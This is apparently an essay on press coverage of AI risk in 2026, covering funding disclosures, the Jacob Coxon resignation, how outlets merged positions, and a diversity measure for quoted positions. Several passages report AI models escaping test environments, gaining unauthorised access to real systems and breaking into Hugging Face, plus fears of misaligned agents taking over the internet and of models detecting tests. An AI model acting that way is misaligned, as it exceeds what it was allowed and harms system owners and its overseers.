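The charge returned in September 2026, when Townhall (2026), a conservative website, objected to "The AI Tipping Point", TIME's cover story for its 12 October issue, by Harry Booth, Naomi Nix and Billy Perrigo. Townhall claimed that Booth and Perrigo were affiliated with Tarbell and that TIME had not told readers. The claim is based on a post on X, whose author also wrote that Moskovitz "controlled" the centre.

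Tani's count of four fellows at Time makes some past connection plausible, but neither Townhall nor the post explains when the connections began or whether they had ended. If Tarbell was paying either reporter when he worked on the cover story, Time should have disclosed it. If a fellowship had ended years before, an editor could reasonably disclose it or leave it out. The donor that provides 89% of Tarbell's money could probably close it, but that is not evidence that Moskovitz decides what its fellows write.

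Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily makes the concerns about AI unfounded, but says nearly everyone calling for action ends up wanting a new agency, new federal mandates and more red tape. Hendrycks's pause, a treaty and a ban on superintelligence would not fit easily into that list.

### The $10 million pledge

On 4 October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would spend that sum by the end of 2027 on grants to newsrooms and other AI reporting projects. Its earlier grants had ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and totaled about $400,000 over four years. The first two awards under the new scheme total $730,000, with $250,000 going to NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 to "Machine Gods", a video show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR.

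Newsrooms make all editorial decisions, but Tarbell publishes a list of subjects it wants to support. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that the list includes investigations of the leading AI companies and their lobbying, AI policy, incidents, China, the labour market and AI's "transformative potential". The list is more varied than Tarbell's critics might expect, and Crosson says the fund will support a wider range of perspectives. But a newsroom hoping for half a million dollars has an incentive to propose a series on one of these subjects rather than on, say, discrimination in lending. Applications close on 11 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the scheme by the grants it makes.

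### Pirate Wires and Jacob Coxon's interviews

Claims about money and publicity came together in the case of Jacob Coxon, whose post about resigning from Anthropic got more than 170 million views. On 24 September, Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him. According to Asianet Newsable, the evidence consists of the accounts of two people familiar with the matter and an email in which DEY. tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. The firm does not publicly list Coxon as a client, and neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

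The report mattered mainly because Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before posting it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

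In *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, the blogger Ann Althouse (2026) suggests that his narrower answer left open whether he had worked with individuals instead of organisations, or with organisations after the post. If DEY. was already acting for him when he spoke to Baier, his answer "Not at all" was misleading. He may have taken "coming out" to mean the decision to speak, but viewers could not have known that.

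The evidence for a plan is weaker. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reposts Pirate Wires' own summary on X, which cites one unnamed source who said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If that is right and the overlap was deliberate, somebody at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand and prepared for it. That would be coordination of publicity between a few people.

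Coxon had other links to the AI safety community. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that before leaving Anthropic he met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague at OpenAI who now works on AI safety, and that Kokotajlo told him quitting was right. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says that he decided alone and then asked friends and community members for advice. They quickly amplified him. Townhall adds that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's foundations, but no other outlet cited here confirms it. Even if he did, the scholarship would not show what anyone planned in 2026.

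The AI researcher Ben Goertzel draws a stronger conclusion from links of this kind in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He thinks that Coxon's fear is heartfelt, but that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined the companies and chose his moment with his network's support. This usefully corrects any article that presented Coxon as a programmer who suddenly became afraid. But it is ordinary to hold a belief for years and to ask people who share it for help.

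Lambert (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the attention in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, arguing that the Hugging Face attack and other news had already made people receptive and that Coxon had no idea what would follow. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings in 2024 and February 2026 without much effect. If publicists could produce 170 million views at will, somebody would probably have done it for those researchers.

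### A client list with Yudkowsky and Gebru on it

A shared publicist is weak evidence of a shared programme. According to Pirate Wires, the firm's clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who would have great difficulty agreeing on the message of a joint campaign. Yudkowsky fears extinction, while Gebru gives priority to present harms and in 2024 co-wrote a paper that traced the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI, including some from Yudkowsky's intellectual circle, to eugenics.

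Readers can see how varied the clients are only if an article names enough of them. Asianet Newsable names both Yudkowsky and Gebru. RedState names Yudkowsky, his institute MIRI, two bodies at Stanford and several foundations that it calls "left-wing institutional money", but leaves out Gebru. Omitting her makes the clients look more like members of one cause.

The three accounts also rest on one investigation, so they count as a single source. Pirate Wires is also a party to the wider argument. Its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. This doesn't make the email false, but an article that examines Coxon's connections should also mention those of Pirate Wires.

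Some of the mobilising after Coxon's post was done openly. Maxime Fournes, who heads the campaign group PauseAI, published an appeal on LessWrong titled "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything", urging supporters not to waste the chance. Reporters covering a campaign to pause AI can quote him.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

The opposite charge is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to obtain rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, accepts that people can reasonably accuse the companies of marketing and regulatory capture, but still thinks the companies' warnings deserve serious attention.

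It is easy to show that Anthropic and OpenAI both gain if customers and investors believe that AI is powerful. People also move between the companies, as Coxon's career shows, and their chief executives sometimes speak at the same time. In September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk took days to endorse Dario Amodei's call to pace development. But Amodei had made that call in a public essay, so they could have replied without any secret coordination.

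Disagreement among AI companies is evidence against a single industry plan. Asianet Newsable notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued against a broad slowdown. If warnings were simply good for business, it would be odd for two of the industry's richest companies not to use them. A single company could still be using them as marketing. To show that, a reporter would need evidence such as an internal message showing that staff chose a warning to increase sales. Without such evidence, a reporter can fairly describe the company's commercial interest and ask how the warning has hurt its business, for example through a delayed product or a lost contract.

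Coxon attracted both charges at once. The Hindustan Times reports that some AI boosters see his exit as part of a coordinated plot, helped by effective altruists, to obtain regulation that favours the biggest companies. This treats activists who want to stop the companies as the companies' partners. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested and accused it of acting irresponsibly, so he probably wasn't trying to advertise it. RedState reports that he still holds shares in OpenAI, which would give him a financial reason to hope that his warnings don't damage that company.

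### Company money in journalism and politics

OpenAI, which complained about Tarbell's donors, is a large donor to journalism itself. OpenAI (2026) lists its support in a company announcement:

- more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for journalism students and teachers at two American universities
- access to its products for the more than 50 news organisations in the American Journalism Project
- training and credits for a programme that has served over 165 newsrooms in Europe, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere
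- a grant in 2023 that helped start an ethics and journalism initiative at New York University

OpenAI also supports AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, which helps local news organisations. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company added $10 million in September 2026, half in cash and half in credits for its own products. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* reports that an outlet with 63 staff received a $150,000 grant from a Lenfest programme that Microsoft and OpenAI support.

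This money mostly pays for engineers and software, while Tarbell's pays for reporting on AI and so is closer to what readers see. But a newsroom that builds its app and archive search on one company's products may hesitate to offend that company, and its business managers will have reasons to stay on good terms with it. Nobody in these disputes cites a study of whether grants from AI companies change coverage either.

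OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention its licensing deals, under which it pays publishers to use their articles. It has signed them with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, with Axel Springer, which owns Politico, and with Time. Time, which Townhall accused of hiding a link to people who fear AI, therefore also has a contract with a company that builds it. The New York Times has a different financial interest, since it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023.

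The word "campaign" is least problematic when it describes political spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both groups have an organiser, a budget and a declared aim. They also oppose each other, so a journalist writing about "the AI industry's campaign" would have to explain which one they meant.

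### What to disclose

A disclosure should say who paid, what for, and how the payer is connected to the story. This can be done in 20 words: "The Tarbell Center pays this reporter's salary. One of its donors, the Future of Life Institute, appears in this article." The disclosure should appear near the top, because a note added after a complaint looks like an admission of wrongdoing even when the reporting is sound. If one donor supplies most of the money, as Coefficient Giving does for Tarbell, the note should name that donor too.

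Newton opens his column with "This is a column about AI. My fiancé works at Anthropic" and links to a fuller statement. This 11-word disclosure lets readers decide how far to discount his opinions. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* told subscribers, on the day it happened, that its reporter Kai Williams was no longer supported by Tarbell and that their subscriptions now paid him. Knowing such dates would have settled much of the argument about TIME.

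Outlets should apply the same standard to every interest in a story. A report that mentions the donors of a non-profit asking for a pause should also mention that the executive opposing it sells AI. If the outlet licenses its articles to the executive's company, the report should mention that too. A 600-word article can't trace the finances of six sources, so the most useful test for what to include is whether whoever pays a source would benefit if readers believed the source's claim.

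Before reporting that someone acted alone, a reporter can ask a more exact question than Baier did: "Did anyone, paid or unpaid, help you write, time or publicise this, before or after you posted it?" The answer would have been much harder to misread.

### When "movement", "network" and "campaign" are fair

| Word | What a reporter should be able to show | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | People share a broad aim and take part under a common name | Effective altruism |
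| Network | Documented links between named people or groups, which the article describes | Horizon's fellows |
| Campaign | An organiser, an aim and a planned series of actions | PauseAI, or Leading the Future |
| Coordinated | An agreed plan, and who was party to it | Possibly the interviews with Coxon and Soares, if Pirate Wires' source is right |

None of these words fits everyone who warns about AI. "The AI safety movement" is reasonable for organisations that describe their work as AI safety and cooperate openly, but not for Gebru or a trade union worried about jobs. "Network" is the easiest to misuse, because almost any two people in a small field are connected, and the word suggests that something passes between them. If they share a funder, a reporter can write "which Coefficient Giving also funds".

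When another outlet alleges a campaign, a reporter can give readers the allegation and the problem with the denial in 18 words: "Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon, who had denied working with third parties." The phrase "Coxon's campaign" is shorter, but it presents the plan as fact, when the plan is in doubt because Pirate Wires had a single source on Soares's interviews.

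## A worked case: one researcher's resignation in September 2026

Regardless of who helped to publicise Jacob Coxon's resignation, reporters had to decide how to present it. Over the following weeks, in response to one short thread on X, they named sides, chose sources, described a danger, reported a probability and judged motives. The thread and most of the replies are public, so readers can compare them with the coverage.

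### From the thread to the November essay

Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematics graduate who worked on training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he changed companies earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and found its efforts sincere. He left after four months because he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

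The industry was already nervous. OpenAI had told reporters the week before that its latest model amounted to AGI, and Altman had warned G20 officials that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a blog post urging extreme caution. But according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026), he also saw a reason to continue, since people may need advanced AI to defend infrastructure against other AI systems.

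Coxon's thread and the Journal's interview appeared on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety research teams at Anthropic, endorsed his warning the same night. Harding reported in the conservative Daily Wire (*Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*) that the post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning. On Wednesday Coxon spoke to Axios, and the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's estimate of the risk. By Thursday the singer Sheryl Crow was urging her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

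Dario Amodei published his essay that Saturday, 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed it. The critics took longer to respond. The Intercept published Lennard's column on 14 September, and other writers attacked Amodei, Coxon or the press over the next ten days. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, described his suspicions on the All-In podcast. Prospect published Philip Ball's essay on 7 October, and Amodei wrote a second essay in November.

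### What eleven people said

The table gives each person's position in their own terms. Coxon's entries combine the Journal interview with his thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in full in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Amodei's come from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sacks's come from *Follow the Power*, an article by his supporter Alexander Muse in the newsletter Amuse on X, so they may show him at his most reasonable. Dave Karpf, who studies technology executives' manifestos, replied to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

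| Speaker | Claim | Probability or time scale | Demand | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Developers believe AI could kill everyone | By the end of the decade; possibly out of control by the end of 2027 | Pacing agreements between US companies, perhaps a temporary ban on improving models' abilities | Companies that race have to cut corners |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI could kill all humans | More than 10% within the next decade | None in his post | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
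| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly in the next few years | None in his post | Senior staff are the most worried |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Nobody is ready for the growth of machine intelligence | None | International coordination | Developers grow models more than they design them, so the results surprise them |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet | 6 to 12 months | Slower gains in ability, outside evaluators, coordination between companies and states | AI is starting to build its successors; the Hugging Face attack |
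| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Cybersecurity will go badly wrong unless people act quickly | None | Pacing, with outside evaluators at OpenAI | He agrees with Amodei |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None | Companies could hold new abilities back from the public | Research itself is unlikely to slow |
| David Sacks, White House | Advocacy groups spread Coxon's message | None | None reported | He thinks the real target of new rules is open-source AI |
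| Natasha Lennard, The Intercept | Talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid known harms | The harm is happening now | Attention to data centres and military AI | Executives and investors profit |
| Dave Karpf, Tech Policy Press | A race between unregulated companies produces the worst outcomes | None | The industry should not police itself | Amodei's company is winning the race |
| Philip Ball, Prospect | The extinction story comes from the AI industry | He thinks the numbers miss the point | Journalists and politicians should question the story | The industry has set the terms of debate |

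Of the eleven, only Hubinger gave a percentage. Four gave time scales, but not all for the same event. Amodei's 6 to 12 months is for a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An editor who put that figure beside Coxon's "end of the decade" would make Amodei seem to expect extinction sooner than Coxon, who resigned in protest.

Coxon, Amodei and Musk could all appear in a story about support for pacing, but they want different things. Coxon would consider a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei does not want training to stop, and writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. Musk's suggestion would limit what companies release but not what they build.

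The critics are just as divided. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei manage it. Sacks thinks regulation would help the companies already in the lead. A paragraph that began "Critics dismissed the warnings" would group Karpf, who wants the companies under outside control, with Sacks, who fears it. Mark Zuckerberg, who argued against a broad slowdown that month, could be grouped with Sacks but not with Lennard.

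### Who are "the people building AI"?

The largest merger of positions in this story came from the people journalists quoted. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and Marks wrote that "AI developers believe" much the same. Even journalists who quoted them accurately passed on a claim about thousands of people who had not spoken.

Coxon's thread casts doubt on that claim. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed the risks to civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understand them but feel they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. This is more informative than the famous sentence and would have made a good second paragraph. He also claimed that executives express more fear in private than in public. *'AI could kill us all'*, in the Indian magazine *Open*, warned that nobody can independently verify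 this last claim.

In an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that "some working on AI development" believe it could threaten human life. "Some" is a better description of the evidence than "the people". Other writers went the opposite way:

- The Financial Times asked "Why the AI race has its creators fearing human extinction", a headline quoted in O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*.
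- Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* attributes Coxon's sentence to "Anthropic researchers".
- The author and computer scientist Cal Newport attributed the employees' posts to the company, and made them a threat as well, in Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Muse makes the same leap as Newport, but from the other political direction. He writes that Hubinger's figure "starts to look like a company estimate" because Anthropic has not disavowed it. But Hubinger had written "I personally think". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He could believe this and still accept that the risk is now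 10%, but his essay is no evidence that he does.

Hubinger and Marks also did not endorse everything in the thread. Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger confirmed that developers fear extinction, but said he believes Anthropic "is trying its best". Fortune (2026) handled this well by reporting that two current employees had confirmed "some of Coxon's assertions".

### Six reports of the same resignation

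Axios, an American outlet known for short bulletins, gave Anthropic's replies the most prominence, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune published *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary by its senior AI reporter, Forlini (2026). The table compares these two articles with the Associated Press report and three reports in other languages, whose headlines are translated here.

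| Report | Headline | Main speakers | Demands it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani, wire agency | "Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development" | Coxon | None |
| Axios, news bulletin | "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans" | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | Regulation or a global pause, attributed to the AI companies |
| Forlini, business magazine | "An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030", followed by a complaint that he offers no answer | Coxon, Hubinger (not by name), two journalists who criticise Coxon | Coxon's appeal to other researchers |
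| Yeniçağ, Turkish newspaper | "Blood-curdling AI confession: It is believed it could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Coxon | Pacing agreements; perhaps a temporary ban |
| Reporter.gr, Greek website | "Anthropic researcher leaves over fears of 'uncontrolled' artificial intelligence" | Coxon, Altman | Government intervention or a coordinated slowdown |
| Infostart, Hungarian website | "AI's leading developers are gambling with humanity's future" | Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki | Extreme caution, with a case for continuing |

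Yeniçağ ran the most lurid headline of the six reports but gave the fullest account of what Coxon wanted, because it printed all his posts. The Associated Press report is sober and accurate but doesn't mention that he proposed anything.

Forlini asks, "So what should we do?" and answers, "Coxon doesn't say." But in the thread he writes that he is optimistic about coordination, that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack have made pacing agreements between American companies more feasible, and that preventing a global race may require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on better models. These few lines don't cover who would enforce an agreement, so her complaint that he was vague is fair, but she should still have told readers what he proposed.

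In its first sentence, Axios described Coxon, Hubinger and Marks as "warning it could destroy humans this decade". It also quoted all three at length, so readers who continued could distinguish their positions. Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. Marks wrote of "the next few years" and included outcomes other than extinction. Later in the item, the editors assure readers that nobody is warning of an imminent high-level threat, which is hard to reconcile with what Marks wrote.

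Left-wing and right-wing headlines about Coxon were surprisingly alike. The British left-wing site Novara Media ran *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026). The right-wing Daily Wire also put "Kill Us All" in quotation marks in its headline, and both sites placed Coxon's remark that no other human activity is this dangerous directly underneath. Novara's headline misquotes Coxon, who wrote "by the end of the decade", as Williamson's article correctly reports. The misquotation lengthens his timeframe by about six years. The Daily Wire opened its article by reporting that the company's "product" could kill everyone, but Coxon was writing about systems that don't exist yet.

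The nouns for Coxon varied more than the headlines' politics:

- "Doomsayer" is the label in The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Coxon thinks that the word "doom" is "kind of silly", as he told an interviewer for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- "Whistleblower" is the word in the headline of that same interview. It usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, but Coxon said in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His fear was that the pressure to race would make it do so.
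- "Worker" appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The word is plain, and the article's first sentence includes his call for other staff to rethink their work.

"Researcher" is accurate and about as short as any of them.

In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the summary under the headline takes only 30 words to attribute the accusation to Coxon and the statement that Anthropic has no plan yet to Hubinger. Two days later, the British opinion site UnHerd focused on conflict in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026).

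A first-day item in the style of Axios could have read:

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says AI's developers believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wants American AI companies to agree on a slower pace. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, but says the company is trying its best. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger published new evidence.

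That is about 60 words, compared with 20 in the sentence that Axios used.

### When Amodei joined the story

Amodei's essay was easier to report than Coxon's thread because it included a numbered plan. Outlook India's headline, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, is accurate, since Amodei writes that "we must slow the pace". The employees' letter in July had asked only for the means to slow down.

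Reporters found it harder to say how far the other executives agreed with Amodei. Altman said that the industry needed to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, which covers the first of Amodei's three steps. In a second article, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Outlook India explained that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Lennard wrote instead that the three men had joined "a chorus of doomsaying voices" and feared an existential risk to humanity. Amodei does fear losing control of AI, but his example is a botnet and the growing damage that might follow.

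Lennard grouped the three men together because she was writing about what they have in common as billionaires whose companies profit from AI. She was also suspicious that they spoke just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Even readers who accept her point about timing need to know that she simplified what the men asked for.

Some mistakes were about events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the second Outlook India article says the incident happened during "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* calls it an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment". Amodei's name for it, "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", doesn't show who attacked whom, and a reporter in a hurry could easily guess wrong.

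### What journalists thought of the coverage

Other journalists also complained within days. Forlini quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected this to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News wrote that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Gizmodo questioned his claim that no other human activity is so dangerous, pointing to greenhouse gas emissions and a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal.

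In one of two Irish Times columns on the subject, O'Connell, who wrote a book partly about people who fear AI, described the world's media as "whipping itself into an anxious (and faintly libidinal) sweat". He then wrote that Coxon put the chance of extinction at about 10% and that Amodei publicly agreed. Coxon's thread contains no percentage, and Amodei's reasons for pacing do not include the figure. It resembles Hubinger's estimate, so O'Connell may have attributed that estimate to Coxon and Amodei.

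*Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) appeared three days later. According to the summary above the column, coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". The headline question, though natural, makes readers choose one person to believe, when they could believe Hubinger about what Anthropic's staff fear, Karpf about Anthropic's incentives, and nobody about the probability of extinction.

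Ball's main objection is that journalists hardly asked how Coxon and Hubinger could know what they claimed to know. He thinks most assumed that the people making the technology must know best. His example is Newsnight's presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, who responded to Hinton's support for Hubinger's figure with "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The objection fits Newsnight better than it fits Forlini, Lorenz or Krietzberg, who were asking for evidence by 10 September.

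A New York Times essay places Coxon in a series of frightening messengers that began with Greta Thunberg, according to *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian summary by Antena 3. The essay connects fears about the climate, Covid and AI, and mentions panics over birth rates, smartphones and the border. This groups people by the tone of their warnings. The essay concedes that some panics will prove more far-sighted than others, but most readers would want to know which ones.

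Brett Neely edits AI coverage at NPR, the American public radio network. In October, in NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough*, he told a colleague that Coxon's resignation had changed the pace of that coverage more than its methods. The week after the story broke, he edited a basic conversation about why people fear for humanity, which tried to separate hyperbole from reasonable concern. He wants reports on harm that is happening now as well as on "whether or not we're building Skynet". Asked whether his team had become "the doomer desk", he laughed and said AI's disruption is already visible while its benefits are still partly theoretical.

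### Testing Karl Bode's charge

The harshest verdict came from the technology writer Karl Bode. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), published on 24 September, he accuses the press of a collaborative "work of fiction" that helped the AI industry. Some of his claims are much better supported than others.

None of the six reports in the table says that software has become conscious and is about to kill everyone. They describe a fear about future systems, and Open explicitly told its readers that Coxon did not mean today's chatbots. The closest they come to reporting consciousness is his remark to Axios that models "know when they're being tested". He was describing how models behave in tests, but a listener could easily take him to mean more.

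The claim that Coxon offered "zero evidence" is right when it comes to extinction. Axios admitted that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" but published them anyway. Muse reports that when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered "No, not yet".

But Bode also calls it "documentably false" that software has escaped control, which is wrong. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Amodei writes that AI has started to help build its successors, though he doesn't claim that it does this without people.

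Bode presents Coxon as a novice who had already got rich. Coxon did spend only four months at Anthropic, as Axios reported on the first day, but Bode leaves out that he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for a combined three years. The "small fortune" is unproven, because Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and Axios gives no value for his OpenAI shares.

**Some reports left out concrete harms.** The Associated Press and Axios reports mention hacking but not jobs, pollution or discrimination, so Bode is right about two of the most widely distributed accounts. Forlini did mention data centres and jobs. Later in the month, *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, on the Irish trade site TechCentral.ie, added electricity and water. It also reminded readers that Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg had just attended a G20 meeting where the US government promoted light regulation.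 Lennard had already devoted a column to the point. Readers of the first day's news would have missed all this.

Bode wrote that nothing had changed when it was still early to judge, 16 days after the thread. By November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company. But Amodei was still presenting speed limits on AI self-improvement as an idea for a law, so Bode's remark that nobody was really pacing the frontier could still be defended.

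Bode also complains that nobody asked Coxon how he had voted. He cites a Fox News interview in which Coxon said Trump "could be a great person to make a deal" with China and agreed with Trump that global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed. The climate remark is a fair reason to doubt Coxon's judgement about risk. The China remark is also a demand for a deal, and it follows from the worry in Coxon's thread about a global race. Bode uses it only to show that Coxon is an unreliable narrator, but a reporter could have asked what the deal should contain.

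### The case for the coverage

An unknown employee's opinion about the end of the world would not normally deserve a week of headlines, but three facts made this one different. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed real break-ins by their own models weeks before. Two current leaders of safety work at Anthropic publicly supported the central warning. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. When a company's head of alignment research says the company has no plan for controlling the systems it is trying to build, that is news even if his 10% estimate is worthless.

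Axios had another reason, because its reporters had been talking for months to dozens of people inside the companies and had found them increasingly frightened. Readers can't check this reporting, but the conversations suggest that the reporters were not relying on Coxon alone. The editors thought it "reckless" not to take seriously people who can see unreleased models. Those people are well placed to know what the models do in tests and what their colleagues say to each other. But their access doesn't give them a track record of predicting extinction, and Ball's objection is strongest on this point.

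Some of the September coverage also made up for slow reporting in the summer. Neely said that NPR did not at first understand how serious the Hugging Face incident was and took a few days to respond properly, partly because the information came out in "dribs and drabs". The sudden interest in Coxon gave Neely's team an audience for slower work.

One result was a report by Huo Jingnan on the outside evaluators whom Amodei and Altman had both promised to admit. The evaluators told her they were not getting enough time with the models, and the researchers she interviewed all said that test results poorly predict how a model will behave. Listeners could use this to judge the one proposal the two rivals shared, whichever of the two men they believed about the apocalypse.

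## Measuring how many positions a body of coverage shows

Comparing six reports of one resignation can show which of them misled readers, but not whether outlets usually merge positions. Bode chose articles that supported his complaint, and an editor could answer him with articles that didn't. In content analysis, researchers avoid this problem by setting rules for choosing and sorting texts before seeing any results, then applying them to every text.

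### Two measures

The simpler measure is the share of attributed statements that come from a group with no named member, such as "experts", "insiders" or "critics". If 10 of an outlet's 50 attributed statements come from such groups, the share is 20%. A statement from "Anthropic researchers, including Evan Hubinger" doesn't count, because readers can check what Hubinger said. A statement from an anonymous source doesn't count either, because the reporter knows who that person is and has agreed not to name them.

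A high share suggests merging but does not prove it, because "critics" may really agree. It shows an editor which sentences to check.

The other measure is the effective number of positions. Counting positions gives one with a single quote the same weight as another with 24. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare a forest of ten equally common species with one where a single species makes up nearly all the trees. Jost's *Entropy and diversity* solves this by calculating how many equally common species would be just as diverse. The effective number of positions is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each position's share of the statements, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all positions.

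Suppose an outlet quotes named people 40 times on what AI developers should do (the figures are invented):

| Position | Statements | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down together | 24 | 0.60 | 0.306 |
| Stop the largest training runs | 8 | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| Continue under legal rules | 4 | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| Speed up | 2 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| Give everyone access to open models | 2 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
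| Total | 40 | 1.00 | 1.158 |

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of 1.158 gives 3.2. The outlet quoted five positions, but its coverage is only as varied as if it had divided its quotes equally among 3.2 positions. Eight statements for each position would give 5, and all 40 statements for one position would give 1.

Skipping the last step leaves the entropy, 1.158, which is harder to interpret. Jost notes that a community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one with eight, but their entropies in base-2 logarithms are 4 and 3. Another common formula, 1/Σp², gives extra weight to the most common categories and produces 2.4 from the same table. Results from two studies are comparable only if both used the same formula and the same list of positions.

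### Choosing outlets, dates and search terms

Searching for "AI" and "extinction" makes extinction seem to dominate AI coverage because the search leaves out articles that don't mention it. Nearly everyone quoted in the results will be talking about extinction, and people who worry about jobs or discrimination will appear mainly as critics of concern about extinction. In the 27-country study of AI harms, fewer than one in ten articles that reported a harm mentioned an existential one.

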